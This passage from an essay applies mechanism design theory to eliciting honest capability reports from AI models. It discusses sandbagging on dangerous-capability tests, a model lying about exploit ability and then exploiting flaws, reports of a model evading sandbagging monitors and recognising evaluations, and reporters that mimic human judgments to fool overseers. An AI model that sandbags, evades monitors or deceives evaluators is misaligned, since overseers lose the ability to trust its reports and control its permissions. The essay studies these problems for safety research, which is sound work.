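- If Ann's value is 2 and Ben's is 1.5, she should win and gain 2 − p. By claiming 1 she escapes the purchase, so she lies whenever p is above 2.

Every price is below 3 or above 2. Fadel and Segal show that no three-bit procedure can be made incentive compatible here, but five bits are enough. The extra bits describe Ben's value precisely enough to set Ann's price.

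Making truthful reporting worthwhile for the agents takes little extra communication whenever the goal is to maximise their total value. After the procedure has chosen an outcome, each agent reports what that outcome is worth to it and receives the sum of the others' reports as a payment, so every agent wants the total to be as large as possible. With two agents and values written in ten bits, these reports add twenty bits, however long the rest of the procedure is.

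For other goals, Fadel and Segal proved that a procedure of b bits needs at most 2^b − 1 bits once incentives count, but they did not know whether ex post incentives ever require close to that many. Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues (2020), in *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness*, showed that the increase can be exponential even with two agents. They also found rules that need little communication when honesty only has to be optimal ex post, but exponentially more when it has to be a dominant strategy. Ex post, honesty has to be best only when the other agents behave as some type of theirs would, while a dominant strategy has to be best even against behaviour that fits no type. The revelation principle turns an ex post mechanism into a dominant-strategy one by collecting full reports, which can take exponentially more communication. Dobzinski (2018), in *Computational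 Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation*, gives a conversion for two-bidder auctions with a sufficiently wide range of possible valuations, where communication grows only polynomially.

These comparisons between kinds of equilibrium do not affect a lone model reporting to its developer, because it has no rivals whose behaviour it must predict. The manager and the expert are closer to that situation, and in their case incentives reverse the advantage of asking in steps.

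Suppose the expert prefers some of the 1,024 actions to others and is paid before anyone can verify the result. If the manager names her goal first, he can recommend his favourite action and claim that it achieves the goal. His payment can depend only on what the two have said, not on whether the recommendation is correct. The manager does better to keep her goal secret and ask for the whole matching of actions to results. Her goal is equally likely to be any of the 1,024 results, so each action has a 1-in-1,024 chance of selection whatever matching he reports, and he gains nothing by lying. Fadel and Segal prove that any procedure that keeps this expert honest takes nearly as many bits as the full report.

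Language models are usually in the position of the expert who hears the question first. A user who asks which software library suits a task reveals the task, so a model with a learned preference for one library can tailor its answer. To keep the task secret, the user would have to ask for a recommendation for every task they might have. A developer often has an easier remedy than the manager, though. If the developer can run the resulting program before assigning the reward, the reward can depend on whether the recommendation worked, and the user can safely ask about only the task at hand.

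### The designer's share of the work

After receiving the report, the designer has to compute an outcome from it. A trained model seems to make this easier. Its weights are a compact description from which the developer can work out its answer about any bundle, so nobody has to write down a billion numbers.

Compact descriptions remove the communication problem but not the computational one. *The Computational Complexity of Truthfulness in Combinatorial Auctions* (Dobzinski and Vondrák, 2018) studies bidders whose valuations have short descriptions and are submodular, which means that an extra item is worth less to a bidder who already has more. If the designer could rely on bidders to be honest, a fast algorithm would guarantee about 63 per cent of the highest possible total value. A truthful mechanism has to give bidders a reason to be honest, and with m items, no fast deterministic mechanism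 of this kind can guarantee a share much better than one over the square root of m. This result assumes that the complexity classes NP and RP differ, as most computer scientists believe. Under a similar assumption, fast randomised truthful mechanisms cannot guarantee a constant share either. The proofs use valuations that contain a hard computational problem, so even the bidder would struggle to find its own favourite bundle at given prices. The paper leaves open whether fast truthful mechanisms perform as badly when bidders can find their favourite bundles easily.

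Conitzer and Sandholm's other criticism in 2004 was that if honest mechanisms are too hard to run, a designer might do better with one that gives agents an incentive to lie. Conitzer's 2006 doctoral thesis, *Computational Aspects of Preference Aggregation*, contains the full construction.

A company has to pick a team of k people from its staff, some of whom are friends. A manager reports what she wants. She either wants one particular team or has none in mind, and all these types are equally likely. Whatever her type, she slightly prefers a team in which no two members are friends. A personnel director, who reports nothing, prefers a team with at least one pair of friends. The designer wants to maximize total payoff and cannot use payments or randomization.

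| Manager's type | Team chosen | Manager | Director | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants team X | X, all strangers | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Wants team X | X, with friends | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Wants team X | Another team, all strangers | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wants team X | Another team, with friends | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| No particular team | Any team of strangers | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No particular team | Any team with friends | 0 | 2 | 2 |

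A manager who wants a particular team X should get X. If the manager has no preference, the designer would rather assign a team with friends, which gives a total of 2 instead of 1. But the manager could then get a team of strangers by claiming to want it. To prevent this, the designer would have to refuse that team even to a manager who really wants it, which would lower the total by at least 2 in an equally likely case and raise it by only 1 when the manager has no preference. The best truthful mechanism therefore gives the manager with no preference a team of strangers whenever one exists. To run it, the designer has to find k people with no friendships among them, which is the NP-complete independent set problem.

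The designer can instead give the undecided manager any team with friends, which is easy to find. She now has a reason to lie, but to lie she must name a team of strangers, so she has to solve the hard problem. If she solves it, she gets the outcome that the best truthful mechanism would have given her, with a total of 1. If she fails, the total is 2, which is better for the designer.

The fourth step of the simulation argument fails here because the manager's old message may not have been her best one. If the designer builds a truthful mechanism from this one, the new mechanism has to find the best lie for her, which means solving the same hard problem.

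The manager has one possible type for each team, plus one type in which she is undecided. With 200 employees and teams of 20, there are more than 10^27 teams, so the expected gain from the undecided manager's failure is less than one part in 10^27. The construction proves that an untruthful mechanism can beat every truthful one, but the difference in total payoff would be too small for a company to notice. The designer's saving in computation is more substantial. Conitzer leaves open whether the result survives when the designer can use payments or randomisation.

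### Profiting from failed lies

Othman and Sandholm, in *The Cost and Windfall of Manipulability*, asked how far the idea extends. They call a mechanism *manipulation-optimal* if it does as well as the best truthful mechanism when agents lie as well as possible, and strictly better when they fail to, however they fail. The definition covers every kind of failure because an agent that cannot find its best lie will not necessarily tell the truth, and may instead submit its best guess at a lie or something arbitrary.

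They reduce the team example to three types of manager, who want a team of strangers, a team with friends, or neither in particular. If the three types are equally likely, the expected total is 10/3 under the best truthful mechanism and 11/3 when the undecided manager fails to lie, so the gain is no longer negligible. This simpler version assumes that a manager who truly wants a team of strangers already has one in mind, since otherwise the hard problem of finding one would hinder honest reports too.

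Their main result is that no mechanism can gain from every failure if an agent has two types, a and b, whose best lies, a′ and b′, differ and lead to different outcomes. If type a sends b′ by mistake, it does no better than with a′, so the designer can gain only if b′ is better than a′ for everyone else, counting the designer's own stake. If type b sends a′ by mistake, the designer can gain only if a′ is better than b′ for everyone else, which contradicts the first condition.

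A model that lies clumsily does not always do less damage to the developer than one that lies skillfully. For example, a model requesting computing time might do best to claim a medium job when it has a small one, and a large job when it has a medium one. If it instead sometimes claims a large job when it has a small one, and sometimes truthfully reports a medium job, at least one of these departures from its best lie leaves the developer no better off.

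The theorem assumes that the designer's payoff depends only on the outcome. A developer deciding how much access to give a model also cares about the model's true abilities, because the same access is riskier when the model is more capable. Neither the impossibility result nor the positive results carry over directly to that case.

Even with one manipulable type per agent, manipulation-optimal mechanisms exist only in some settings. A designer facing a single agent cannot have one if its only goal is to maximize that agent's payoff, because the agent's mistakes lower that payoff. It can have one if it also has preferences of its own. Such mechanisms also exist when the goal is to maximize the total payoff of several agents, but Othman and Sandholm rule them out in dominant strategies when the agents are alike and the rules treat them alike, which they describe as the most common setting.

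### Honest as far as the agent can tell

A designer can give agents a better use for any lies they find, instead of hoping that they will lie badly. *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2011) starts from the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, the standard way to make honesty a dominant strategy when the goal is to maximise total value. The mechanism pays each agent the sum of the others' reported values, as described above, plus an amount that the agent cannot influence, so each agent shares the designer's goal.

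A lie can help such an agent only by leading to a better outcome, so no lie helps if the designer always finds the best one. But finding the best outcome is often NP-hard, and if the designer uses a fast approximate algorithm instead, an agent may gain by reporting a false value that happens to lead the algorithm to a better outcome. Nisan and Ronen prove that this is almost unavoidable in combinatorial auctions, where a VCG-based mechanism that doesn't always find the best outcome can be truthful only if it sometimes withholds an item from the only bidder who wants it.

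Their remedy is the *second chance mechanism*. Each agent reports its type and may also submit an *appeal*, a short program that takes everyone's reports and returns different ones to feed to the algorithm. The mechanism runs the algorithm on the original reports and on the reports each appeal returns, then picks the outcome that is best according to the original reports.

Suppose a bidder values two items at $3 million together and $1 million each, and notices that the algorithm often finds a better allocation when the bidder reports that each item alone is worth nothing. In an ordinary VCG-based auction, the bidder might tell that lie and risk a worse allocation. In the second chance mechanism, it reports its true values and puts the lie in its appeal, which the mechanism uses only if it improves the allocation.

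This supports a weaker kind of truthfulness. An action is *feasibly dominant* if the agent knows of no situation where another action would do better. Nisan and Ronen prove that an agent always has a truthful, feasibly dominant action if it looks for lies only by studying the designer's algorithm, without trying to exploit the other agents' appeals. The proof also requires a time limit on appeals at least proportional to the time that the algorithm and the agent's own search take. When they published the method, nobody had tested it, and they had found no natural limit on computation under which honesty is an equilibrium in the usual sense.

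Language models can write programs, so it is practical to ask them for an appeal. If a model becomes better at finding useful lies, the developer can preserve the argument for honesty by raising the time limit. With no limit, reporting truthfully with an optimal appeal is a dominant strategy. But the method depends on payments that align the model's interests with the developer's. It gives no incentive for honesty to a model that hides an ability in order to keep its permissions, because that model's objective favours an outcome that is worse for the developer.

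### Relying on what the agent cannot do

Computational hardness has a longer history as a defence against manipulation in voting, where the case for it is stronger. Gibbard's theorem shows that every significant voting system that does not involve chance can be manipulated, so there is no truthful mechanism to choose instead.

Conitzer makes existing voting rules harder to manipulate by adding a preliminary round. The organisers pair up the candidates, eliminate the less popular one in each pair, and apply the usual rule to the survivors. If the other votes leave many pairs exactly tied, a strategic voter decides all of those pairs with a single ballot, and each result can represent a true or false value in a logical formula. The proof arranges the other votes so that the voter's favourite wins only if these values satisfy the formula. Finding the right ballot is therefore as hard as solving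 such formulas in general, which is NP-hard. If the organisers draw the pairs at random after the vote, or in stages while collecting the votes, the problem moves into complexity classes that computer scientists believe are even harder.

These results concern the hardest cases. NP-hardness means that no known method is fast on every instance, but a method can still succeed on nearly all the instances that occur. Nisan and Ronen raise this objection to the whole approach, and Conitzer goes further with an impossibility result suggesting that no reasonable voting rule is usually hard to manipulate. The preliminary-round proofs also need the number of candidates to grow without limit. With ten candidates, there are 3,628,800 possible ballots, and a computer can try them all.

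As models improve, faster hardware alone will do little to weaken such a defence if the problem really needs exhaustive search. A thousand times more computing power lets a searcher handle only about ten more yes-or-no choices, since 2^10 is 1,024. The defence is weaker in ordinary cases, where a clever shortcut replaces the search. A model that can run code doesn't have to discover the shortcut, because it can call a standard solver that people have refined over decades. The relevant limit is what the model can do with all its tools, which a test of the model alone will underestimate.

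There is little direct evidence on how well current models find profitable lies in hard problems, but two of the 2026 experiments described earlier suggest that it is risky to rely on their being unable to. The newer of the two Llama models bid optimally where the older one rarely did, and the GPT-5.4 models chose more consistently when reasoning was on, without any new training. Neither experiment involved an NP-hard manipulation, and the strongest models of late 2026 are much more capable than those Llama models.

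How much a developer could lose depends on what happens if the agent does solve the problem. The team example is reassuring because a successful liar only brings about the best truthful outcome, which the designer was unable to compute. In an election, however, a voter who solves the problem can put a favourite in office against the wishes of the others, and the preliminary round does not limit the damage.

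When the undecided manager names a team of strangers, her message is identical to that of a manager who sincerely wants that team, so the designer cannot tell from the reports that the defence has stopped working. A developer who relies on the problem being hard therefore has to test each new model on that problem, with code and solvers available and a reward for solving it. A model that benefits from seeming incapable has a reason to fail this test too, so only a success is conclusive.

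## Finding which false reports the model can make

The simulation argument assumes that an agent could have sent any message the designer enters for it. This assumption does not hold when the message is a test result, because a model can fail a test on purpose but cannot pass one that is beyond its abilities. A developer therefore has to find out which false reports a model can make before relying on the argument.

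### Limits on what an agent can claim

*Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) studies agents whose true type limits which types they can claim to be, a setting now called *partial verification*. For example, anyone can say she has $20 in her pocket, but someone with only $10 cannot put $20 on the table (Strausz, 2017, *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*).

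Such limits often help the designer. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2021) considers loan applicants, who all want the same outcome whatever their finances. If every applicant could make every claim, all would make the most favourable one and the lender would learn nothing. Lenders can tell applicants apart only because someone with large debts and no job cannot pass as wealthy.

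Green and Laffont also worked out when the revelation principle still holds. Their *nested range condition* requires that if A can pass as B, and B can pass as C, then A can pass as C. Arrival times satisfy it when customers can pretend to have arrived later than they did but not earlier. A customer who came at noon can claim to have come at one, a customer who came at one can claim two, and the noon customer can claim two as well. The condition fails when each type can make itself look slightly better than it is, but not much better. Singh and Wittman (2001) suggest that the condition may be too restrictive for many economic settings.

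### A rule that works because someone lies

Suppose there are three types of applicant, all of whom want to be accepted.

| True type | Can claim to be | Designer's wish |
|---|---|---|
| A | A or B | Reject |
| B | B or C | Accept |
| C | C | Accept |

In a truthful mechanism, type B reports "B", so the designer has to accept that report to accept type B. But then type A also reports "B" and is accepted. No truthful mechanism can therefore accept B and C while rejecting A.

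The designer can succeed by accepting only the report "C". Type C tells the truth, type B falsely claims to be C, and type A cannot make that claim. Green and Laffont's original example, which Strausz restates, has the same pattern of possible claims, and all three types prefer the same outcome there too.

If the designer applies the simulation argument to this rule, the designer promises to enter "C" for anyone who reports "B", because type B used to send "C". Type A now reports "B", and the designer enters "C". The fourth step of the proof rules out a gain from this lie by assuming that A could have sent "C" itself, but A could not have done so.

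Strausz repairs the principle by separating an agent's claim about its type from the evidence it presents. The agent can first claim to be any type, and the mechanism then chooses both an outcome and the evidence that the agent must present. An agent that says "B" must present itself as C to be accepted. Type A cannot produce that evidence, so it gains nothing by saying "B", and all three types can report their types truthfully. But B still has to present itself as C, and the designer still has to know which evidence to demand from each type.

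Zhang and colleagues prove that when the revelation principle fails, finding the best mechanism is NP-hard, even if there are only two outcomes and all types share the same preferences. If imitation is also transitive, they can find the best deterministic mechanism quickly for types with shared preferences.

The hardness matters less when there are few types. Kephart and Conitzer (2015) show in *Complexity of Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs* that with a fixed number of types, a designer can check whether a rule is achievable by trying every assignment of messages to types. A developer who sorts models into three levels using ten possible test results would have 10^3 = 1,000 assignments to try.

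### Lies that cost something

Often an agent can make a false report, but only by spending money or effort. *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs* (Kephart and Conitzer, 2021) extended Green and Laffont's condition to this case. Kephart's 2017 thesis, which has the same title, gives an example in which Pam sells a crate of produce to Beth. The crate is fresh, decent or rotten, and Beth wants to accept it unless it is rotten. A sale is worth 20 to Pam. She can use dyes and scents to make rotten produce look decent for 10 or fresh for 30, and to make decent produce look fresh for 10.

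If Beth accepts every crate that looks decent or better, Pam can spend 10 disguising a rotten crate as decent and still gain 10. If Beth accepts only crates that look fresh, Pam spends 10 disguising a decent crate and sells it, but she leaves a rotten one alone because disguising it would cost more than the sale is worth. Beth gets what she wants under the second rule, but only because Pam disguises the decent crates.

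Payments can restore honesty here. Suppose Beth pays 12 less for a crate that looks decent and 5 less for one that looks fresh. Pam now gains 8 by selling a decent crate as it is and only 20 − 10 − 5 = 5 by disguising it as fresh. She would lose 2 by making a rotten crate look decent.

The general conditions depend on what the designer is free to change when replacing the old mechanism with a truthful one. Write c(A, B) for what it costs type A to claim to be B, with honest reports free. The revelation principle holds for every possible set of outcomes and preferences exactly when the relevant condition holds for all types A, B and C:

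| Designer may change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Payments and agents' final payoffs | c(A, C) ≤ c(A, B) + c(B, C), or B cannot reach A even through a chain of possible claims |
| Payments, but not final payoffs | c(A, C) ≤ c(A, B) + c(B, C) |
| Final payoffs, but not payments | c(A, C) ≤ c(A, B) whenever B can claim C at all |
| Neither | Every lie is free or impossible, and the nested range condition holds |

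The inequality in the first two rows is the triangle inequality, meaning that a direct route costs no more than a detour. Pam's costs violate it because making rotten produce look fresh costs 30 directly but only 20 in two smaller steps of 10 each.

The exception in the first row matters for trained models. In the three-type example, suppose acceptance is worth 20 to everyone and the designer pays 20 to any agent that reports "A". Type A no longer gains by claiming to be B, and neither B nor C can collect the payment, because neither can pass as A. The designer can now accept honest reports of B and C, even though the nested range condition fails.

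Such payments would be expensive for a lender, but a developer can raise a model's training reward at almost no cost and usually has no reason to hold the model's payoff fixed. The first row therefore applies during training. If the developer can only grant or withhold permissions, the last two rows apply, and their conditions are much stricter.

Kephart's other example shows that insisting on honesty can lead to a worse outcome. A city stocks food banks in four districts, whose residents can travel to another district at a cost. The city wants residents of all districts to end up equally well off. The best plan in which everyone stays in their own district scores 30 on the city's scale. A plan in which residents of the western district travel south scores 35, because stocking the food they need in the west would attract people from the north.

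### Abilities that a model can hide but not fake

Bergemann and colleagues restore the revelation principle by assuming that imitation is transitive. In their framework, one type can imitate another if it can pass every evaluation that the other can. In their leading case, model A can imitate model B if it can carry out all of B's actions and has information at least as good. A model can then hide an ability but cannot fake one. This relation is automatically transitive, because if A can do everything B can, and B can do everything C can, then A can do everything C can.

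Their Proposition 1 states that mechanisms of any form produce exactly the same outcomes as direct mechanisms in which the agent reports its type honestly and then follows the designer's recommendation. The agent sends a message, receives a reply, privately learns something about the world and then acts. The proof has five steps:

1. Take any mechanism and an equilibrium of it, and write x(r) for the message that type r sends. The model requires that if type t can pass as r, then t can send every message that r can.
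2. Build a direct mechanism. When an agent reports r, the designer enters x(r) into the old mechanism and sees the reply. It then recommends the plan that r would have followed, with an action for each thing the agent might learn, and keeps the rewards that went with x(r).
3. An agent that reports honestly and follows the plan produces the old outcome. The plan contains only actions that type r can carry out.
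4. Suppose type t reports r and then acts as it likes. It can report r only if it can pass as r, so by the first step it could have sent x(r) itself and then taken the same actions. That did not pay in the old mechanism, so it does not pay here.
5. Conversely, every direct mechanism is a mechanism whose messages are claims about types. Transitivity ensures that it meets the requirement in the first step, because a type that can pass as r can also make every claim that r can.

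The three-type example breaks the requirement in the first step. A can pass as B, and B can send "C", but A cannot.

### Lying and then disobeying

The fourth step has to cover an agent that lies and then ignores the recommendation, a combination Bergemann and colleagues call a *double deviation*. A designer who checks for lying and disobedience separately can miss it.

Suppose a developer asks a model whether it can exploit security flaws. If the model reports that it can, the developer blocks exploits and gives a reward of 1 for patching a flaw. If the model reports that it can't, the developer gives a reward of 0.9 for the patch and blocks nothing, assuming there is nothing to block. Exploiting a flaw is worth 5 to a model that can do it.

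A capable model that answers honestly earns 1 and can't earn more by disobeying. If it lies but still patches the flaw, it earns 0.9. If it lies and then exploits the flaw, it earns 5, so lying and disobeying benefit the model only when it does both.

The developer can prevent this by blocking exploits after either answer, and a model that really is incapable loses nothing. Bergemann and colleagues use the same approach more generally, prohibiting every action outside the plan for the reported type. It works only if the developer can recognise and stop the prohibited actions. If an exploit looks like an ordinary patch to the monitoring system, the model can still carry out the double deviation.

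### When a test score decides what a model may do

*Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance on a test. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have policies that require stronger safeguards for models that show dangerous capabilities. Such policies can lead a model to sandbag even if it does not understand them. Bergemann and colleagues note that repeated selection can also lead to sandbagging, because developers retrain or remove the models they catch misbehaving and keep the rest.

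They use a simple model, which we can illustrate with spending. The right amount to spend on a job is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, in millions of dollars. The AI agent learns this amount but wants to spend b more, where b is its bias. It cannot handle jobs larger than c, its capability. The developer sees a test score, sets a spending cap and suffers a loss equal to the square of the error.

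A cap prevents some overspending but leaves too little for the largest jobs. The two effects balance at a cap of 1 − b, so a developer who knew everything would set the cap at 1 − b or c, whichever is lower. A developer who relies on test scores must also avoid caps that fall as scores rise, because a stronger model can always match a weaker one's score and would sandbag to get a higher cap.

Suppose first that more capable models are less biased. A medium model has capability 0.8 and bias 0.3, and a strong one has capability 1 and bias 0.1. The ideal caps are 0.7 for the medium model and 0.9 for the strong one. The strong model would do worse by pretending to be medium, and the medium model cannot pretend to be strong, so the developer does as well as if it knew both models' types.

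Now suppose that more capable models are more biased, with b = 0.1 for the medium model and 0.4 for the strong one. The ideal caps are 0.8 and 0.6, so the strong model sandbags to get 0.8. If the two models are equally likely, this raises the developer's average loss from 0.042 to 0.049. Its best policy is to give both models a cap of about 0.71, which brings the average loss to 0.047. The developer then gains nothing by testing, because the cap no longer depends on the score. Bergemann and colleagues prove both results for a continuous range of capabilities. If bias first rises and then falls with capability, the best policy gives intermediate models a common cap and relaxes it for the most capable.

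Testing is futile in the second case only because the developer can adjust nothing but the cap. In the numerical example, the strong model's own expected loss is 0.171 under a cap of 0.6 and 0.072 under a cap of 0.8. With a bonus of 0.1 for a high score, the strong model would do better by revealing its strength and accepting the tighter cap, and the medium model could not claim the bonus. This is the same remedy as rewarding type A for honesty. The reward must at least offset the model's extra loss under the tighter cap, and a developer may have no such reward to offer after training.

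The model also assumes that the developer knows how bias varies with capability. The developer cannot learn this from test scores alone, yet the value of testing depends on it.

In practice, a developer tests and deploys a model repeatedly. In Tian's dynamic version of the revelation principle, revised in October 2026, the agent can combine a false report with whatever action is then best for it in every period, considering how both will affect its later treatment. Suppose a high score earns a reward of 1 today, but a low score brings permissions worth 0.3 in each of the next five periods. By scoring low, the model gives up 1 to gain 1.5, so a reward that looks sufficient for a single test is too small. Tian also shows that learning an agent's type does not generally solve the developer's problem if the agent's actions remain hidden.

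### Can real models pass as any weaker model?

Proposition 1 needs imitation to be transitive, and current models' abilities are uneven. According to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic's Opus 5 matches the company's larger Mythos 5 on many evaluations and beats it on some. But Anthropic reports that the later Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost every cybersecurity test.

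Transitivity can hold even when models have uneven abilities. If each of two models can do something that the other can't, neither can fully pass as the other, and the proof allows for such pairs. But transitivity can fail when a developer checks different claims with different tests. Suppose the developer accepts a claim to be type B if the model passes a coding test, and a claim to be type C if it passes a security test. Model A can pass only the coding test, B can pass both, and C can pass only the security test. Then A can claim to be B, and B can claim to be C, but A cannot claim to be C, which is the same three-type failure described earlier. The developer can fix this by requiring any model that claims to be B to pass both tests.

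A second difficulty is that underperforming convincingly is a separate skill. In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked models to score a given percentage of their normal score on four-option multiple-choice questions. The table shows the percentage of questions they answered correctly.

| Requested share of normal score | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
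|---|---|---|
| No request | 96.8 | 97.6 |
| 80% | 98.0 | 96.8 |
| 60% | 98.0 | 91.6 |
| 40% | 22.4 | 12.8 |

Neither model came close to the intermediate scores they were asked for. When asked for 20 per cent of its normal score, Opus 5 got 1.2 per cent of the questions right. Guessing would give about 25 per cent, so a score that low shows that the model knows the answers.

Gan and colleagues had more success with fine-tuning. They trained a small Qwen model on the answers of a weaker one, with an adjustable strength, and came within 1.9 points of their target scores on average. But at the strongest settings, up to 97 per cent of the new errors fell on a single answer letter, while no naturally weak model in the comparison had as much as 30 per cent of its errors on one letter. On questions that required calling software tools, the fine-tuned model's errors looked much more like those of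 a weaker model.

Prompted models can leave similar traces. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Llama-3-8B was told to underperform and did so largely by favouring particular answer positions, choosing two options for 58 per cent of its responses. On some tasks, models cannot feign failure. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes models that stated in their reasoning that they intended to sandbag on a coding task and then wrote correct code.

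The false reports a model can make therefore depend on what the developer examines. If the developer looks only at the total score, fine-tuning can make a model score almost anywhere below its true level. If the developer also examines the pattern of errors, many of these imitations fail. But this closer check can make imitation intransitive. A strong model might imitate a medium one, and a medium model a weak one, while the gap between strong and weak is too large to disguise. If the developer wanted to give wide permissions only to the medium and weak models, the situation would match the three-type example. The rule that works would give wide permissions only to models that look weak, and rely on the medium model to sandbag. The experiments above did not test a chain of three models, so they do not show how often this happens.

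Bergemann and colleagues assume that every type can report itself truthfully, but a model with an ability may fail to show it under a particular prompt, or may refuse to. OpenAI counts refusals as successes in some dangerous-capability tests, according to a passage quoted in *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next*. This gives an upper bound on the model's ability, which the model can lower by giving wrong answers but not by refusing.

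The newest models appear better at hiding what they can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model, when prompted to, seems able to sandbag without being caught by monitors designed to detect sandbagging. The monitors can read the model's written reasoning, but Astra often writes little of it. OpenAI adds that it would be difficult to tell deliberate failure from inability by looking only at the model's actions. The news site Transformer quotes the company's conclusion that it "would likely be unable to catch" covert sandbagging.

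OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) notes that these findings come largely from tests that instruct the model to evade monitoring. They are therefore evidence that it can do so, but little evidence that it is inclined to. Low rates of spontaneous misbehaviour are less reassuring if the model can recognise a test. When Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra at its highest reasoning effort, the model voiced awareness of the evaluation in 50.6 per cent of samples.

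A model that sandbags well enough to convincingly imitate every weaker model fits the premise of Proposition 1 more closely than one that sandbags poorly. The developer can then use the revelation principle to consider only truthful mechanisms, but those mechanisms have to deter more false reports.

A developer can find out which lies are possible by having people try to produce them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team prepares models, some of which sandbag, and a blue team has to identify the sandbagging models without accusing the honest ones. Gan and colleagues note that imitation can evade detectors that rely only on a model's outputs. A developer could run such a game for each pair of capability levels and list every imitation the blue team misses as a possible lie. If the list includes level A passing as B and B passing as C, but not A passing as C, the developer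 needs either a fuller set of tests or a reward for admitting to being A.

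## Matching the report format to what the model represents

A report is false only if the agent could have given a true one instead. In a direct mechanism it always can, because its own type is among the possible messages. Developers rarely give a model such a complete set of answers. They ask for a sentence, a number or a ticked box, but the model's private information is a pattern of *activations*, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a prompt.

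A developer has to know which answer would be true before asking whether a model has a reason to answer truthfully. The report format may offer fewer answers than the model has relevant states. The model also learned in training how to put its states into words, and those words may not match the states. Even when they do, several descriptions may be true of the same state and lead to different outcomes.

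### Four types and two boxes

Suppose a coding model knows how many hours of human review its work needs, and that 1, 2, 6 and 9 hours are equally likely. The form has two boxes, "light review" and "heavy review". The developer assigns a number of hours to each box, and the developer's loss is the square of the error.

The meaning of a label such as "light" depends on which jobs the model usually gives that label, so the form alone can't establish whether ticking "light" for a six-hour job is a lie. The developer's best response to the report depends on the same pattern.

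| Jobs that get "light" | Hours for "light" | Hours for "heavy" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.67 | 6.17 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 1.25 |
| 1, 2 and 6 | 3 | 9 | 3.5 |

The loss could be zero with four boxes, but two boxes allow only two possible outcomes, so no reward for honesty can bring the loss below 1.25.

A weaker form of the revelation principle still holds. For any equilibrium of a two-message mechanism, the developer can replace each message with a description of the types that send it. "Light" might become "four hours or less". By the simulation argument, reporting truthfully is then an optimal choice. Writing the dividing line into the question thus gives honesty a definite meaning again.

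The line between "light" and "heavy" still has to suit the model's incentives. Suppose the model prefers the outcome closest to 2.5 hours less review than its work needs. If the options are 1.5 and 7.5 hours, a model with a six-hour job ticks "light", because 1.5 is closer to its preferred 3.5 hours. The developer can make it just willing to tick "heavy" by offering 0.5 and 6.5 hours instead, but this raises the average loss to 2.25. Of that loss, 1.25 comes from the coarse form and 1 from accommodating the model's preference for less review.

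Economists have studied such forms since the 1980s. Green and Laffont (1987), in *Limited Communication and Incentive Compatibility*, were among the first to look for the best mechanism when agents have too few messages to describe themselves fully. Much of this early work allowed only one round of messages. Reiter and Reichelstein (1988), in *Game Forms with Minimal Message Spaces*, found that a mechanism generally needs a larger set of messages when agents act in their own interest, an early version of what Fadel and Segal call the communication cost of selfishness.

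Mookherjee and Tsumagari (2012), in *Mechanism Design with Communication Constraints*, allow any number of rounds of communication. In one example, two agents jointly produce 0, 1 or 2 units, worth 0, 38 and 50 respectively. The first agent's cost per unit is 0 or 10, with equal probability. The second agent's is 0, 30 or 100, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Each agent can send one bit. If everyone knew both costs, the expected surplus would be 12. When the agents report at the same time, it is at most 10.

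If the second agent hears the first one's report before answering, the loss falls to 1.5. The second agent still sends one bit, but what that bit tells us can now depend on the first agent's report. When the first agent's cost is 0, it is more useful to know whether the second agent's cost is 100. When the first agent's cost is 10, it is more useful to know whether the second agent's cost is 0. A developer who can ask a model only one yes-or-no question should likewise choose it after learning everything else that affects the decision.

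Several rounds also create new ways to lie. In a one-round direct mechanism, a liar has to impersonate another type. Mookherjee and Tsumagari describe a three-round exchange in which an agent can be one of three types but has eight strategies. It can give one type's answer after one message from its partner and another type's answer after a different message, a combination that no honest type would produce. They prove that the designer can still set payments that deter all such deviations whenever the ordinary conditions against impersonation hold. Their proof covers a setting where each agent produces a single quantity and has a single cost parameter, and where extra output is always relatively cheaper for agents with lower costs.

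In the same setting, they prove that the designer does strictly better by letting agents choose their own output than by choosing it for them from limited reports. With complete reports, this advantage disappears because the designer can copy any decision the agents would make. But an agent that cannot report everything it knows can still act on all of it. In the review example, the developer could let the model book its own review hours, which would make all four levels available again. This works only if the model's reward correctly penalizes both wasted hours and missed faults. Otherwise, delegation lets the model book the light review that its reward favors.

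### The translator and the simulator

A more detailed report format doesn't help if the model's answers are unrelated to its internal state. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), shows how this could happen in an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond.

The core of the SmartVault is a *predictor*, which takes camera footage and a planned series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People approve plans whose predicted footage looks good, but some plans might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the resulting footage correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its computation, even though the footage doesn't show it.

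The developers therefore add a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can train it only on scenes where they know the answer. For example, they might let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is obvious. At least two very different reporters would answer all these training questions correctly:

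- The *direct translator* takes what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions, and gives that answer.

The translator and the simulator disagree only when the footage would fool a person. If the diamond is gone but the footage looks normal, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

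Suppose the developers train on 10,000 scenes and label every one correctly. The simulator and the translator both score 10,000. If the developers are instead fooled in 50 scenes, the simulator reproduces their mistakes and still scores 10,000, while the translator scores 9,950. Mistakes in the labels therefore push training towards the simulator.

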